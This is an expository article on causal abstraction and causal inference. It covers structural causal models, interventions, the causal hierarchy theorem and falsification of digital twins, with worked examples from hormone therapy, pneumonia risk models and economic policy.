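# Causal abstraction as a test of whether a simple causal model predicts interventions in a richer system

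## Causal models, interventions and levels of description

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model and a simple one of the same system. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one when it correctly predicts how the system behaves, both on its own and when someone intervenes on it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, list studies that apply the idea to weather patterns, human brains, batteries, epidemics and artificial neural networks.

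Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a model with a few variables can stand in for a system with thousands or billions of them. Scientists routinely use such models. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) mentions models of heart disease that include blood cholesterol but ignore the other chemicals in the blood, and models of the brain that replace 100 billion neurons with the average activity of its regions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) adds the example of a political scientist who explains an election by the behaviour of groups rather than individual voters. Each of these models leaves out nearly everything about its system. It may describe the usual course of events very well and still mislead anyone who wants to change something, such as a diet or a campaign.

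Causal abstraction tests whether a simple causal model predicts the effects of interventions in a more detailed system. A researcher intervenes on the detailed system and summarises the result in the terms of the simple model, then makes the corresponding intervention in the simple model and checks whether the two results agree. Stating the test exactly requires definitions of a causal model, an intervention and a summary.

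### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, an equation that fixes each variable from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over outside inputs. The outside inputs are influences that the model takes as given, such as chance or the weather. In symbols, each variable Xᵢ obeys

Xᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ (its "parents") and Uᵢ for its outside input. Many authors call the same object a structural equation model. The equals sign has a direction here. Causes stand on the right and the effect on the left, so nobody may rearrange an equation to make the effect a cause, as one could in algebra.

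To simulate the system with the model, we draw values for the outside inputs and compute each variable from its equation, causes before effects. The observational distribution is the joint distribution of the variables that these draws produce when nobody intervenes.

Rubenstein and colleagues give a small example, which they read as a room with two light bulbs and a window. B₁ and B₂ record whether each bulb is on (1) or off (0), and L records whether there is light in the room:

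B₁ = E₁  
B₂ = E₂  
L = 1 if at least one of B₁, B₂ and E₃ is 1, and otherwise L = 0

E₁, E₂ and E₃ are independent outside inputs, and each equals 1 with probability 1/2. E₁ and E₂ turn the bulbs on or off, and E₃ is the daylight at the window. The three inputs have eight equally likely combinations, and the room is dark only when all three are 0, so the observational probability of light is 7/8.

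### Interventions

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X so that X takes the value x regardless of its usual causes, and leaves all the other equations unchanged. For example, unscrewing bulb 1 is the intervention do(B₁ = 0), which replaces the equation B₁ = E₁ with B₁ = 0. Light now depends on bulb 2 and the window alone. Two coin tosses have four equally likely results, only one of which gives no light, so the probability of light falls to 3/4. Unscrewing both bulbs, do(B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0), leaves only the window, and the probability falls to 1/2.

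An interventional distribution is the joint distribution of the variables after a particular intervention. An ordinary statistical model with fixed parameters implies a single joint distribution. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that a structural causal model implies a family of joint distributions, one for each intervention, including the observational distribution, which corresponds to no intervention.

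The room example has no long chains of causes, so it cannot show which way effects travel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) shows this with a gas grill. The knob sets the gas level, the gas level sets the flame once someone presses the igniter, and the flame cooks the meat. With the knob on high, the meat comes out well done. If someone sets the flame to low by outside means, overriding the gas supply, the meat comes out rare, but the knob and the gas level stay on high. The intervention cuts the flame off from its causes and changes only what the flame affects. Randomised drug trials aim to do the same by using a coin toss to decide who takes the drug, so that education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it, as they normally would.

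The grill model has no variable for oxygen, but its equations hold only while the air has enough oxygen to feed the flame. Any causal model depends in this way on conditions it leaves out.

The operation do(B₁ = 0) changes a model's equations, whereas unscrewing a bulb is a physical act. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, call the first an intervention and the second an action. A causal model makes a testable prediction about an action only once somebody has decided which intervention the action counts as. Unscrewing bulb 1 and flipping its switch both put it out, so it is easy to count both as do(B₁ = 0).

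A modeller also has to state the allowed interventions, which are the ones the model is supposed to be right about. In the room that Rubenstein and colleagues describe, nobody can reach the light switch and there are no curtains, but anyone can take out a bulb. So the allowed interventions are to do nothing, remove either bulb, or remove both.

### Seeing and setting

Seeing that a variable has a value and setting it to that value are different operations and can lead to different conclusions. Suppose someone looks into the room and finds it dark. The room is dark in only one of the eight results, and bulb 1 is off in that one, so the observer can be certain that bulb 1 is off.

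Suppose instead that something forces the room to be dark regardless of the bulbs and the window. This intervention, do(L = 0), replaces the equation for L with L = 0. It leaves the equation B₁ = E₁ unchanged, so bulb 1 is still on half the time. Nobody could carry out do(L = 0) with the means available in the room, so it is not an allowed intervention, but the equations still determine its effects.

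| What happens | Probability that bulb 1 is on | Probability of light |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| Someone removes bulb 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Someone removes bulb 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Someone removes both bulbs | 0 | 1/2 |
| Someone sees that the room is dark | 0 | 0 |
| Someone forces the room dark | 1/2 | 0 |

The last two rows differ because darkness is evidence about the bulbs only if its usual causes produced it, and an intervention overrides those causes. Likewise, seeing light raises the probability that bulb 1 is on from 1/2 to 4/7 (1/2 divided by 7/8), but forcing the room to be light leaves it at 1/2. In the usual notation, P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y given that one sees X = x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y after one sets X to x.

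Seeing and setting sometimes give the same probability. In this model, nothing that influences bulb 1 influences anything else, so an observer should give light a probability of 3/4 whether they see that bulb 1 is off or unscrew it themselves. The two probabilities differ if a single switch controls both bulbs, so that E₁ and E₂ are always equal. An observer who sees bulb 1 off then knows that bulb 2 is also off, so only the window can supply light and the probability is 1/2. Unscrewing bulb 1 reveals nothing about the switch, so bulb 2 is still on half the time and the probability of light is 3/4. The switch is a common cause of both bulbs, or a confounder, and such common causes are a standard reason why observations alone give the wrong answer about an action.

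### Low-level and high-level models

Causal abstraction compares two models. The low-level model is the detailed one, or the system itself, and the high-level model is the simpler one whose predictions are being tested. These terms are relative, so a model of neurons is high-level compared with a model of molecules but low-level compared with a model of beliefs and desires.

A state of a model is a complete list of values for its variables. The state map, written τ (tau), is the function that turns each low-level state into a high-level state. In the standard example, a litre of gas contains about 10²² molecules, and a low-level state records the motion of every one. The state map reduces these motions to two numbers, the temperature and the pressure. Rubenstein and colleagues compare such a map to a coarse measuring device, and a thermometer in effect carries out the temperature part of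 this one.

Molecular motions determine temperature and pressure, but many different motions produce the same values, so an intervention that sets the temperature does not specify the motions. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) gives a similar example from recordings of neurons. Fixing the exact moment at which every neuron fires also determines whether the group shows a rhythm of 30 beats a second, but producing that rhythm can leave the individual firing times open. One high-level intervention may therefore correspond to a vast number of low-level ones, and the high-level model makes the same prediction for all of them.

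Beckers and Halpern give an example in which 99 voters vote for or against a proposition, and the campaign can air one, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each vote, for each advertisement and for the total. The high-level model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and keeps only the number of votes in favour from each group, the two advertisements and the winner. Voters within each group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The state map adds up the votes within each group and determines which side has the majority. It reduces 2⁹⁹ possible patterns of votes, about 6 × 10²⁹, to 34³ = 39,304 combinations of group totals.

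This example allows interventions only on the advertisements. If someone forced the third voter to vote in favour, it would be unclear which change to the group totals this should correspond to. So the test needs a rule that matches low-level interventions with high-level ones, as well as the state map. The high-level model passes if, for every allowed intervention, its prediction has the same distribution as the summarised low-level outcome.

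### Neural networks as causal models

An artificial neural network fits the definition of a structural causal model exactly. Its variables are its activations, the numbers that its units compute. The equation for each activation is the arithmetic that computes it from the activations feeding into it, and the outside inputs are the texts or images that the network receives, drawn from whatever range of cases a researcher wants to study. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out this correspondence item by item, with running the network on a random input and recording the activations being the same as drawing a sample from the observational distribution. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, prove that every feedforward network, in which signals pass from layer to layer without loops, has a corresponding structural causal model. The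 result also covers recurrent networks, which contain loops, once each time step has its own copy of the variables. To intervene, a researcher overwrites an activation in the middle of a run and lets the rest of the computation continue. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call networks "completely closed and controlled systems", since a researcher can read and change every internal value, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

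Such access gives researchers, in a sense, every low-level causal fact about a network, down to the last weight. But as Geiger and colleagues (2025) observed, these facts do very little to help a human reader understand why the network behaves as it does. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, recall an experiment by Jonas and Kording (2017), who applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a microprocessor. The microprocessor was fully observable and modular by design, yet the tools failed to recover its meaningful high-level properties. A high-level model offers a testable explanation of a network's behaviour. For a network that adds three numbers, the model might be "add the first two, then add the third". Researchers can then test whether some part of the network holds the intermediate sum by swapping in the value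 that part takes on a different input.

### Where the idea came from

Causal modelling goes back to the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s, but work on levels of description is much more recent. In 2004 Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, studied variables that are functions of other variables. Their example was total cholesterol, which combines one kind that causes heart disease with another that prevents it. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt then worked out how to build high-level variables from detailed measurements by grouping together whatever has the same effects. They began with the pixels of an image, in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014), and went on to construct causes and effects jointly. Rubenstein and colleagues supplied a general definition in 2017, with a state map and an explicit set of allowed interventions.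 Beckers and Halpern found this definition too permissive, because a convenient choice of probabilities, or of the rule that matches interventions, could make two models seem to match despite real differences. They proposed a series of stricter definitions. The one they expected to be most useful, constructive abstraction, gives each high-level variable its own separate group of low-level variables. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues applied it to the internal workings of trained neural networks. They found that a language model which judged whether one sentence follows from another partly reproduced the steps of a logical derivation. In July 2026 Méloux and colleagues wrote that the field still had no agreed general metric for the validity of a high-level model.

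## Why matching the observed data does not settle what interventions do

Two causal models can predict the same observations of a system but different results when someone intervenes on it. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, call two models observationally equivalent if they have the same observational distribution, and interventionally equivalent if they also have the same interventional distributions. Because some interventions have no counterpart in the real world, they also define interventional equivalence relative to a restricted set of interventions. The two models must then have the same observational distribution and the same distribution under every intervention in that set. Causal abstraction needs this restricted version because a high-level model only has to be right about its allowed interventions.

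### Two models with opposite arrows

Suppose two variables, A and B, have a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve). Both have mean 0, A has variance 1, and B has variance 2. Their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together, is 1. These numbers fully determine the distribution, so we can't learn anything more about A and B by observing them.

At least two structural causal models produce exactly this distribution. In both models, the outside inputs U₁ and U₂ are independent. N(m, v) stands for a normal distribution with mean m and variance v.

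Model A → B:  
A = U₁, with U₁ distributed as N(0, 1)  
B = A + U₂, with U₂ distributed as N(0, 1)

Model B → A:  
B = U₂, with U₂ distributed as N(0, 2)  
A = B/2 + U₁, with U₁ distributed as N(0, 0.5)

In the model A → B, the variance of B is 1 + 1 = 2, and its covariance with A equals the variance of A, which is 1. In the model B → A, the variance of A is 2/4 + 0.5 = 1, and the covariance is half the variance of B, or 2/2 = 1, so both models fit the observed data perfectly.

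The intervention do(B = 5) leaves the equation for A unchanged. In the model A → B, that equation is A = U₁, which does not contain B, so A keeps the distribution N(0, 1). In the model B → A, substituting B = 5 into the equation gives A = 2.5 + U₁, so A follows N(2.5, 0.5).

| | Model A → B | Model B → A |
|---|---|---|
| A when nobody intervenes | N(0, 1) | N(0, 1) |
| A when someone sees that B = 5 | N(2.5, 0.5) | N(2.5, 0.5) |
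| A when someone sets B = 5 | N(0, 1) | N(2.5, 0.5) |
| B when someone sets A = 5 | N(5, 1) | N(0, 2) |

Suppose an engineer sets B to 5 to push A above 2.5. This works half the time if B causes A, but less than 1% of the time if A causes B.

The example simplifies one by Weichwald and Peters, which also has a third variable that depends on both A and B. Setting that variable changes neither A nor B, so the two models are interventionally equivalent relative to interventions on it. A modeller who claimed to be right only about those interventions could use either model.

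Statisticians often choose between models by their likelihood, which is the probability (or probability density) that a model assigns to the data. Here both models have the same likelihood for any sample. As Weichwald and Peters point out, a program that fits by maximum likelihood may then pick an arrow because of its starting values, its optimisation method or rounding errors. The coefficients it reports have no causal meaning unless some further assumption gives them one.

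### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: observational, interventional and counterfactual. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, describe them as a hierarchy in which each level requires more detailed information than the one below. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, illustrates them with aspirin. The observational question is how many people who take aspirin recover from their headaches. The interventional question is how many patients would recover if we gave them aspirin. The counterfactual question is whether Alice, who took no aspirin, would have recovered if she had taken it.

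Models can make the same predictions for every intervention and still make different counterfactual predictions. De Lara shows this with a fictitious drug trial in which health scores average 7.82 at a dose of 4 and 9.75 at a dose of 6, with a variance of 1 around each average. Alice received a dose of 4 and scored 5, which is 2.82 below average. Such models can differ in their predictions of what she would have scored at a dose of 6.

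In one of De Lara's models, each patient stays equally far above or below the average at every dose, so Alice would have scored 9.75 − 2.82 = 6.93. In another, patients who fall below the average at doses under 5 rise above it by the same amount at doses over 5, so Alice would have scored 9.75 + 2.82 = 12.57. The normal distribution is symmetric, so both models predict the same spread of scores at each dose. A randomised trial therefore cannot distinguish them, because it gives each patient only one dose.

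Causal abstraction compares models by the effects of interventions. The reversed arrow shows that comparing them on observed data cannot, in general, replace this test.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The reversed arrow is an example of a general result. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove that for practically every structural causal model, the facts at a lower level of the hierarchy do not determine all the facts at a higher level. When the lower-level facts do determine all the higher-level ones, they say that the higher level "collapses" to the lower one. For example, the interventional level collapses to the observational level for a system's true model M if every model of the same variables that shares M's observational distribution also shares all its interventional distributions.

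The causal hierarchy theorem covers models without causal loops that have finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values. It states that the models in which any level collapses to a lower one form a set of measure zero. We can represent each model as a point in a space, counting models that agree on every counterfactual as the same point. The models with a collapse take up no volume in that space, just as a line on a sheet of paper takes up no area. A model picked at random from any smooth probability distribution over the space has probability 0 of having a collapse.

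That is exactly what "almost always" means in the claim that the levels almost always remain distinct. There are exceptions. For example, if X is a coin toss and Y always copies X, the observational and interventional facts determine all the counterfactual ones.

However, every exception concerns the step from interventions to counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues show that the observational level never fully determines the interventional one. Ibeling and Icard's *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) obtains the same result in a framework that also allows infinitely many variables.

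The proof constructs an alternative to any model in which some variable affects another. In the alternative, a single hidden outside input determines all the variables, and none of them affects any other. Such a model can reproduce any joint distribution. For A and B, the input would determine both values together, so setting either variable would leave the other unchanged.

If no variable in the model affects another, the rival contains an effect that observations do not reveal. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, treatment and recovery look like two independent coin tosses, yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4. So the absence of a correlation does not rule out an effect.

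A larger sample of the same kind would not settle the matter, because it would only improve our estimate of the observational distribution, which the theorem already assumes we know exactly. A million more readings of A and B would give us better estimates of two variances and a covariance that both models match anyway. Bareinboim and colleagues add that more computing time would not help either.

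### What does close the gap

Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, but researchers have to supplement their observations with either an assumption about causes or the results of an experiment. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summarized this requirement as "no causes in, no causes out". *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) likewise describes the field as one that needs assumptions beyond those of associational analysis.

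Matching the observed data does settle what interventions do if the causal graph is known and there are no hidden common causes. A causal graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes. De Lara proves that two models are interventionally equivalent if they have the same graph, independent outside inputs and the same observational distribution.

The reason is that the graph splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable, namely the distribution of that variable given its direct causes. For the graph A → B the split is

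P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

An intervention replaces the factor for the variable it sets and leaves the other factors unchanged. We can estimate those remaining factors from observations, as long as the values the intervention sets also appear in the data. With the graph A → B, do(B = 5) replaces P(B | A) and leaves P(A), so A follows N(0, 1). With the graph B → A, the joint distribution factors as P(B) × P(A | B), and the same intervention replaces P(B), so A follows P(A | B = 5), which is N(2.5, 0.5). The data are identical in both cases, so the difference between the predictions comes from the graph.

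The result requires both a shared graph and independent inputs. The two models of A and B have independent inputs but different graphs, and they predict different effects of interventions. Models with the same graph can also differ in their predictions if a hidden common cause links the inputs. For example, B = 2A + U₂ fits the same data when U₂ has variance 2 and covariance −1 with A, but do(A = 5) then gives B a mean of 10 rather than 5.

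Sometimes researchers know the graph and that certain variables share hidden causes. They can then try to use Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting interventional probabilities in terms of observational ones. When this rewriting succeeds, the graph and the data together identify the effect, leaving only one possible value for it. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that this is not always possible, because for some graphs and questions, models with the same graph and observational distribution still imply different answers.

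If the graph is unknown, researchers can sometimes recover all or part of it by restricting the kinds of model they consider. Weichwald and Peters review several such restrictions:

- **Independences.** Suppose X and Z are correlated, but the correlation vanishes once we hold Y fixed. If we assume that every independence in the data comes from the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel, we can rule out X → Y ← Z. The graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z all remain possible.
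- **Linear equations with inputs that are not normally distributed.** If there are also no hidden common causes, observations alone reveal the whole graph. The reversed arrow escapes this result because its inputs are normal.
- **Linear equations with normal inputs of equal variance.** This also reveals the graph. It would select A → B, whose inputs both have a variance of 1, over B → A, whose inputs have variances of 2 and 0.5.

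A restriction such as equal variances can decide the direction of the arrow between A and B. Both models fit the data perfectly, so the data do not favour equal variances. A researcher who assumes them without other grounds is in effect choosing the arrow's direction.

Experiments reduce the reliance on such choices. If an experimenter sets B at random, as in a drug trial, any remaining dependence between A and B must come from a direct or indirect effect of B on A. One experiment on B would therefore distinguish A → B from B → A.

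An experiment on B would not distinguish A → B from the model in which a hidden source produces both variables, because A stays at N(0, 1) in both models. Distinguishing them takes a second experiment, on A. Weichwald and Peters cite a result by Frederick Eberhardt that if hidden variables are possible, researchers may need as many targeted experiments as there are observed variables. In a targeted experiment, they know exactly which variables they have changed. Such experiments are rare in neuroscience because stimulating a brain from outside affects wide areas at once.

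Even a full set of experiments cannot distinguish some causal graphs from each other. In *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection*, Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues (2025) consider graphs with hidden common causes and selection effects. A selection effect is a correlation that arises from the way cases enter a sample. For example, obesity is associated with higher mortality in the general population, but could be associated with lower mortality among hospital patients, because underweight patients are often seriously ill. Carey and colleagues determine exactly which of these graphs no intervention on the observed variables can tell apart. They also find pairs of graphs that interventions can distinguish but passive observation cannot.

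### Refuting a model without experiments

Observations can still show that some claims about interventions are false. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*. A digital twin is a simulation that predicts how a real process, such as a patient's illness, will develop in response to actions. They call a twin interventionally correct if it gives the right distribution of outcomes for every available sequence of actions, from almost any starting state.

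A twin's output can match records of the real process even when the twin is wrong about what interventions do. Cornish and colleagues give the example of a fleet of cars. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but sends one with old pads into a skid. The drivers know how old their pads are, and those with old pads avoid braking hard. The records do not include the age of the pads, so they make hard braking look effective for every car. Checking twins against these records would therefore lead us to reject a twin that describes the whole fleet correctly and accept one that describes only cars with new pads.

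Cornish and colleagues prove that if the people who produced such records sometimes chose other actions, even infinitely many records are not enough to certify a twin without further assumptions. One possible assumption is that nothing outside the records influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. A randomised trial guarantees this by design, but ordinary hospital records rarely satisfy it. Cornish and colleagues therefore look for consequences that must hold if the twin is correct and test whether the data contradict them, rather than trying to confirm the twin.

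The method builds on bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. Suppose that 60% of patients received a drug and 70% of those survived. Nobody knows how many of the other 40% would have survived if treated. If none of them had, treating everyone would have given a survival rate of 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. If all of them had, the rate would have been 42% + 40% = 82%. The true rate lies between these bounds, whatever led the doctors to treat some patients and not others.

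A twin that predicts 90% survival must therefore be wrong. A twin that predicts 70% matches the records for treated patients but could still be wrong, and one that predicts 50% could be right.

The width of these bounds equals the share of patients who did not receive the treatment. Nearly all patients will not have received a given long sequence of doses, so the bounds for that sequence exclude very little. Cornish and colleagues therefore derive bounds for subgroups defined partly by how patients develop during treatment, such as elderly patients whose blood pressure has stayed high. A given sequence may be common in such a subgroup, which would make the bounds narrower. They also prove that nobody can tighten their bounds without adding assumptions.

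The researchers tested the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, against intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston. The records covered the first four hours of care for 11,677 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The actions were hourly doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers used 5% of the patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses about 14 bodily quantities and kept the rest for the tests. They compared the records with 26,115 simulated patients, correcting for the number of tests.

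The data contradicted Pulse on 10 of the 14 quantities. The tests rejected 24 of 94 hypotheses for chloride in the blood and 21 of 94 for sodium. Pulse's errors were consistently too low for chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose. Manski's original bounds, which don't use the subgroups, led to far fewer rejections, such as only 1 of 46 for chloride.

Comparing Pulse directly with the records would have been misleading. For bicarbonate in the blood, its predictions were closer to the observed averages in one case than in another, but the test refuted only the closer one. This is possible because the bounds are tighter when more people in a subgroup received the treatment, so a small discrepancy can refute the twin in one subgroup while a larger one does not in another.

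Weichwald and Peters state that observational data alone cannot falsify an interventional model. This is true of any structural causal model that reproduces the observational distribution, including both models of A and B, because the bounds hold for every such model and its predictions therefore always fall within them. Pulse predicts the effects of given doses but does not model how doctors choose them, so it has no observational distribution that could match the hospital's. Some of its predictions conflict with every causal model that could have produced the hospital's records, which is why the records can refute it.

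A twin that passes all the tests may still be wrong, since its errors may lie inside the bounds or in subgroups that nobody examined. The method also assumes that the process will behave in future as it did when the hospital collected the data. Cornish and colleagues recommend also assuming that there are no hidden common causes when there is good reason to do so, because this can reveal more about the twin than falsification alone.

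## Models that fit the data and mispredict interventions

Models that fit the data can mispredict interventions in several ways. Some omit a common cause. Others correctly describe a system as it is run now but fail when someone runs it differently. Each kind of error requires a different experiment to detect.

### A hidden common cause

Suppose that a variable U, which nobody has recorded, influences both X and Y, and that neither X nor Y influences the other:

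X = U + e₁  
Y = U + e₂

U, e₁ and e₂ are independent, and each follows N(0, 1). X and Y then both have variance 2. Their covariance is 1, which is the variance of the part they share.

A researcher who has records of X and Y alone, and who assumes that X causes Y, will fit a line with a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of X, or 1/2. The fitted model is

X = V₁, with V₁ distributed as N(0, 2)  
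Y = X/2 + V₂, with V₂ distributed as N(0, 1.5)

This model gives Y a variance of 2/4 + 1.5 = 2 and a covariance with X of 1, so it reproduces the observational distribution exactly. When we observe X = 4, Y has a mean of 2 because a high X is evidence of a high U, and the model predicts this mean correctly.

Under do(X = 4), the fitted model still predicts a mean of 2 for Y. In the real system, the equation for Y does not contain X, so Y keeps its mean of 0. The fitted model therefore predicts that Y will exceed 2 half the time, but it does so only about 8% of the time.

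The low-level model contains U, X and Y, and the state map drops U. The high-level model fails the test for interventions on X but passes for interventions on Y, because do(Y = 4) leaves X at N(0, 2) in both models.

Measuring U would solve the problem, because a regression of Y on X and U gives X a coefficient of 0 and U a coefficient of 1. But researchers often have only a rough indicator of the common cause, such as W = U + e₃, where e₃ is another independent N(0, 1) error. A regression on X and W gives each a coefficient of 1/3. The predicted mean of Y under do(X = 4) then falls from 2 to 4/3, so adjusting for the indicator removes only a third of the error.

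A common cause can reverse the apparent sign of an effect. Suppose that X lowers Y, with Y = −0.2X + U + e₂. The slope in the observed data is then −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so X appears to raise Y.

Setting X at random would reveal the true effect. In the original example, X and Y would no longer be correlated.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Hormone replacement therapy relieves menopausal symptoms such as hot flushes, and prevents bone loss. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, annual prescriptions in the United States rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because doctors hoped for further benefits. Several observational studies from this period reported much less coronary heart disease among women who used hormones. A 1998 meta-analysis of these studies estimated a relative risk of 0.70 for oestrogen alone (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.75). For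 oestrogen combined with a progestin, it was 0.66 (0.53 to 0.84), or about a third less disease than among other women.

The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to the combined therapy or a placebo. The organisers stopped this part of the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. The women on hormones developed coronary heart disease at 1.29 times the rate of those on the placebo (1.02 to 1.63) and had strokes at 1.41 times the rate (1.07 to 1.85).

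Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the conflict over heart disease, since the two confidence intervals for combined therapy do not even overlap.

A hidden common cause is one possible explanation. Women who chose hormones may have had healthier diets or habits than other women, and *Effect of Hormone Replacement Therapy on Cardiovascular Outcomes*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, does not rule this out. But later work also found a problem with when the observational studies began to follow the women.

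In the trials, combined therapy increased heart attacks mainly in the first years of use, and the relative risk then fell. *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains that the observational studies started with women who were already taking hormones, most of whom were past the early years of higher risk.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a group of untreated women has 10 heart attacks a year. An equally large group that starts treatment has 20 in the first year and 8 in each later year. A trial that follows both groups for two years finds 28 heart attacks in the treated group and 20 in the untreated group, a ratio of 1.4. A study that enrols the treated women after their first year finds 8 a year in the treated group and 10 in the untreated group, a ratio of 0.8. Both counts are correct, and the example includes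 no common cause of treatment and heart attacks. But a woman deciding whether to start treatment needs the trial's ratio, because she cannot skip the first year.

Researchers could check this explanation because the Women's Health Initiative also ran an observational study. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* compares 53,054 women from that study with the 16,608 in the trial. Once the analysis accounted for how long each woman had used hormones, the observational findings on coronary heart disease were consistent with the trial's.

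*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) took a related approach to the Nurses' Health Study, one of the observational studies that had suggested a benefit. It imitated the trial's design and its "intention-to-treat" analysis, which compares people by the treatment they were assigned at the start, whether or not they kept to it. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* explains that such designs are used because comparing periods on hormones with periods off them does not correspond to any trial of starting the treatment.

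The trial also enrolled older women, with an average age of 63.2. According to *The Controversial History of Hormone Replacement Therapy*, most were more than a decade past their last period, whereas some of the earlier observational studies had included women who began treatment near the menopause. This difference led to the hypothesis that hormones do more good than harm if women start them early. The trial's result is therefore a poor guide to how hormones would affect a woman of 50.

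The finding of harm also does not extend to every kind of hormone therapy. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that the trial's oestrogen-only arm, which continued until 2004, found no significant increase in coronary heart disease. The meta-analysis of 10 randomised trials, with 38,908 people, found no effect of hormone therapy on coronary events. The evidence against the observational estimate is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general harm, because the pooled trials do not reproduce the reduction of a third.

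The model behind the observational estimate had one variable for hormone use, which had the same value for a woman in her first month of treatment and a woman in her tenth year. Total cholesterol similarly combines a harmful kind and a protective one. The model omitted the fact that the effect depends on the time since a woman started treatment, and perhaps since her menopause.

### Asthma and pneumonia

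In the mid-1990s, an American project used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. One program learned explicit rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger to these patients.

Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explained that hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was effective enough to account for the difference. Caruana's later paper, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the project's doctors suggested this explanation when the researchers asked them about the rule.

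The records showed how patients fared under existing care, which the project proposed to change. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 11% of patients without asthma die under the usual treatment. Of those with asthma, 5% die in intensive care, but 20% would die at home. A model fitted to the records predicts death rates of 5% for patients with asthma and 11% for the others, so it ranks patients with asthma among the safest to send home. If the hospital sends them home, their death rate rises to 20%.

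This error can occur without a hidden common cause. Asthma affects survival both by making pneumonia more dangerous and by prompting doctors to treat it more aggressively. A model without a treatment variable merges these two routes. It can correctly predict asthma's total effect as long as doctors keep responding to asthma in the same way. But it cannot represent the project's intended intervention, which would have set the treatment and so removed the second route.

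Testing the model on more patients from the same records would not have revealed the problem. Caruana and colleagues worked with 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and kept 4,352 of them for testing. They scored each model by the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Their own model scored 0.857, and a logistic regression scored 0.843. Both had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and because the same pattern held in the test patients, it improved the models' scores.

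Caruana and colleagues found the error by inspecting their generalised additive model, which adds up a separate risk score for each feature of the patient and for a few pairs of features. A user can plot the score for asthma, see that it is negative, and delete or redraw it. The plots also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected, but had not confirmed, that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

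The original project's team had more accurate neural networks but chose logistic regression for use with patients. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, for example by retraining them without that feature, but they worried that a network might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received more aggressive treatment, a network could recommend sending them home.

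Inspecting a model exposes a misleading correlation only if the reader already has reason to suspect it. Doctors knew that asthma was dangerous, but they may not know enough to question the next feature. Caruana and colleagues warn that their plots still show correlations, and that the plot for one feature can change when other features are added or removed. No one tested experimentally whether patients with asthma would do much worse without hospital care. That claim rests on medical knowledge, and randomly withholding care to confirm it would usually be unethical.

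### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s, many economists used statistical models of the whole economy to compare policies. These models included a version of the Phillips curve, a relation in which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment. Interpreted causally, the curve suggested that a government could permanently lower unemployment by permanently raising inflation.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that the success of econometric models in short-term forecasting was no evidence that they could evaluate policies. Even if the estimates had no errors, equations that described the economy perfectly under one policy might stop holding when the policy changed, because people would change how they made decisions.

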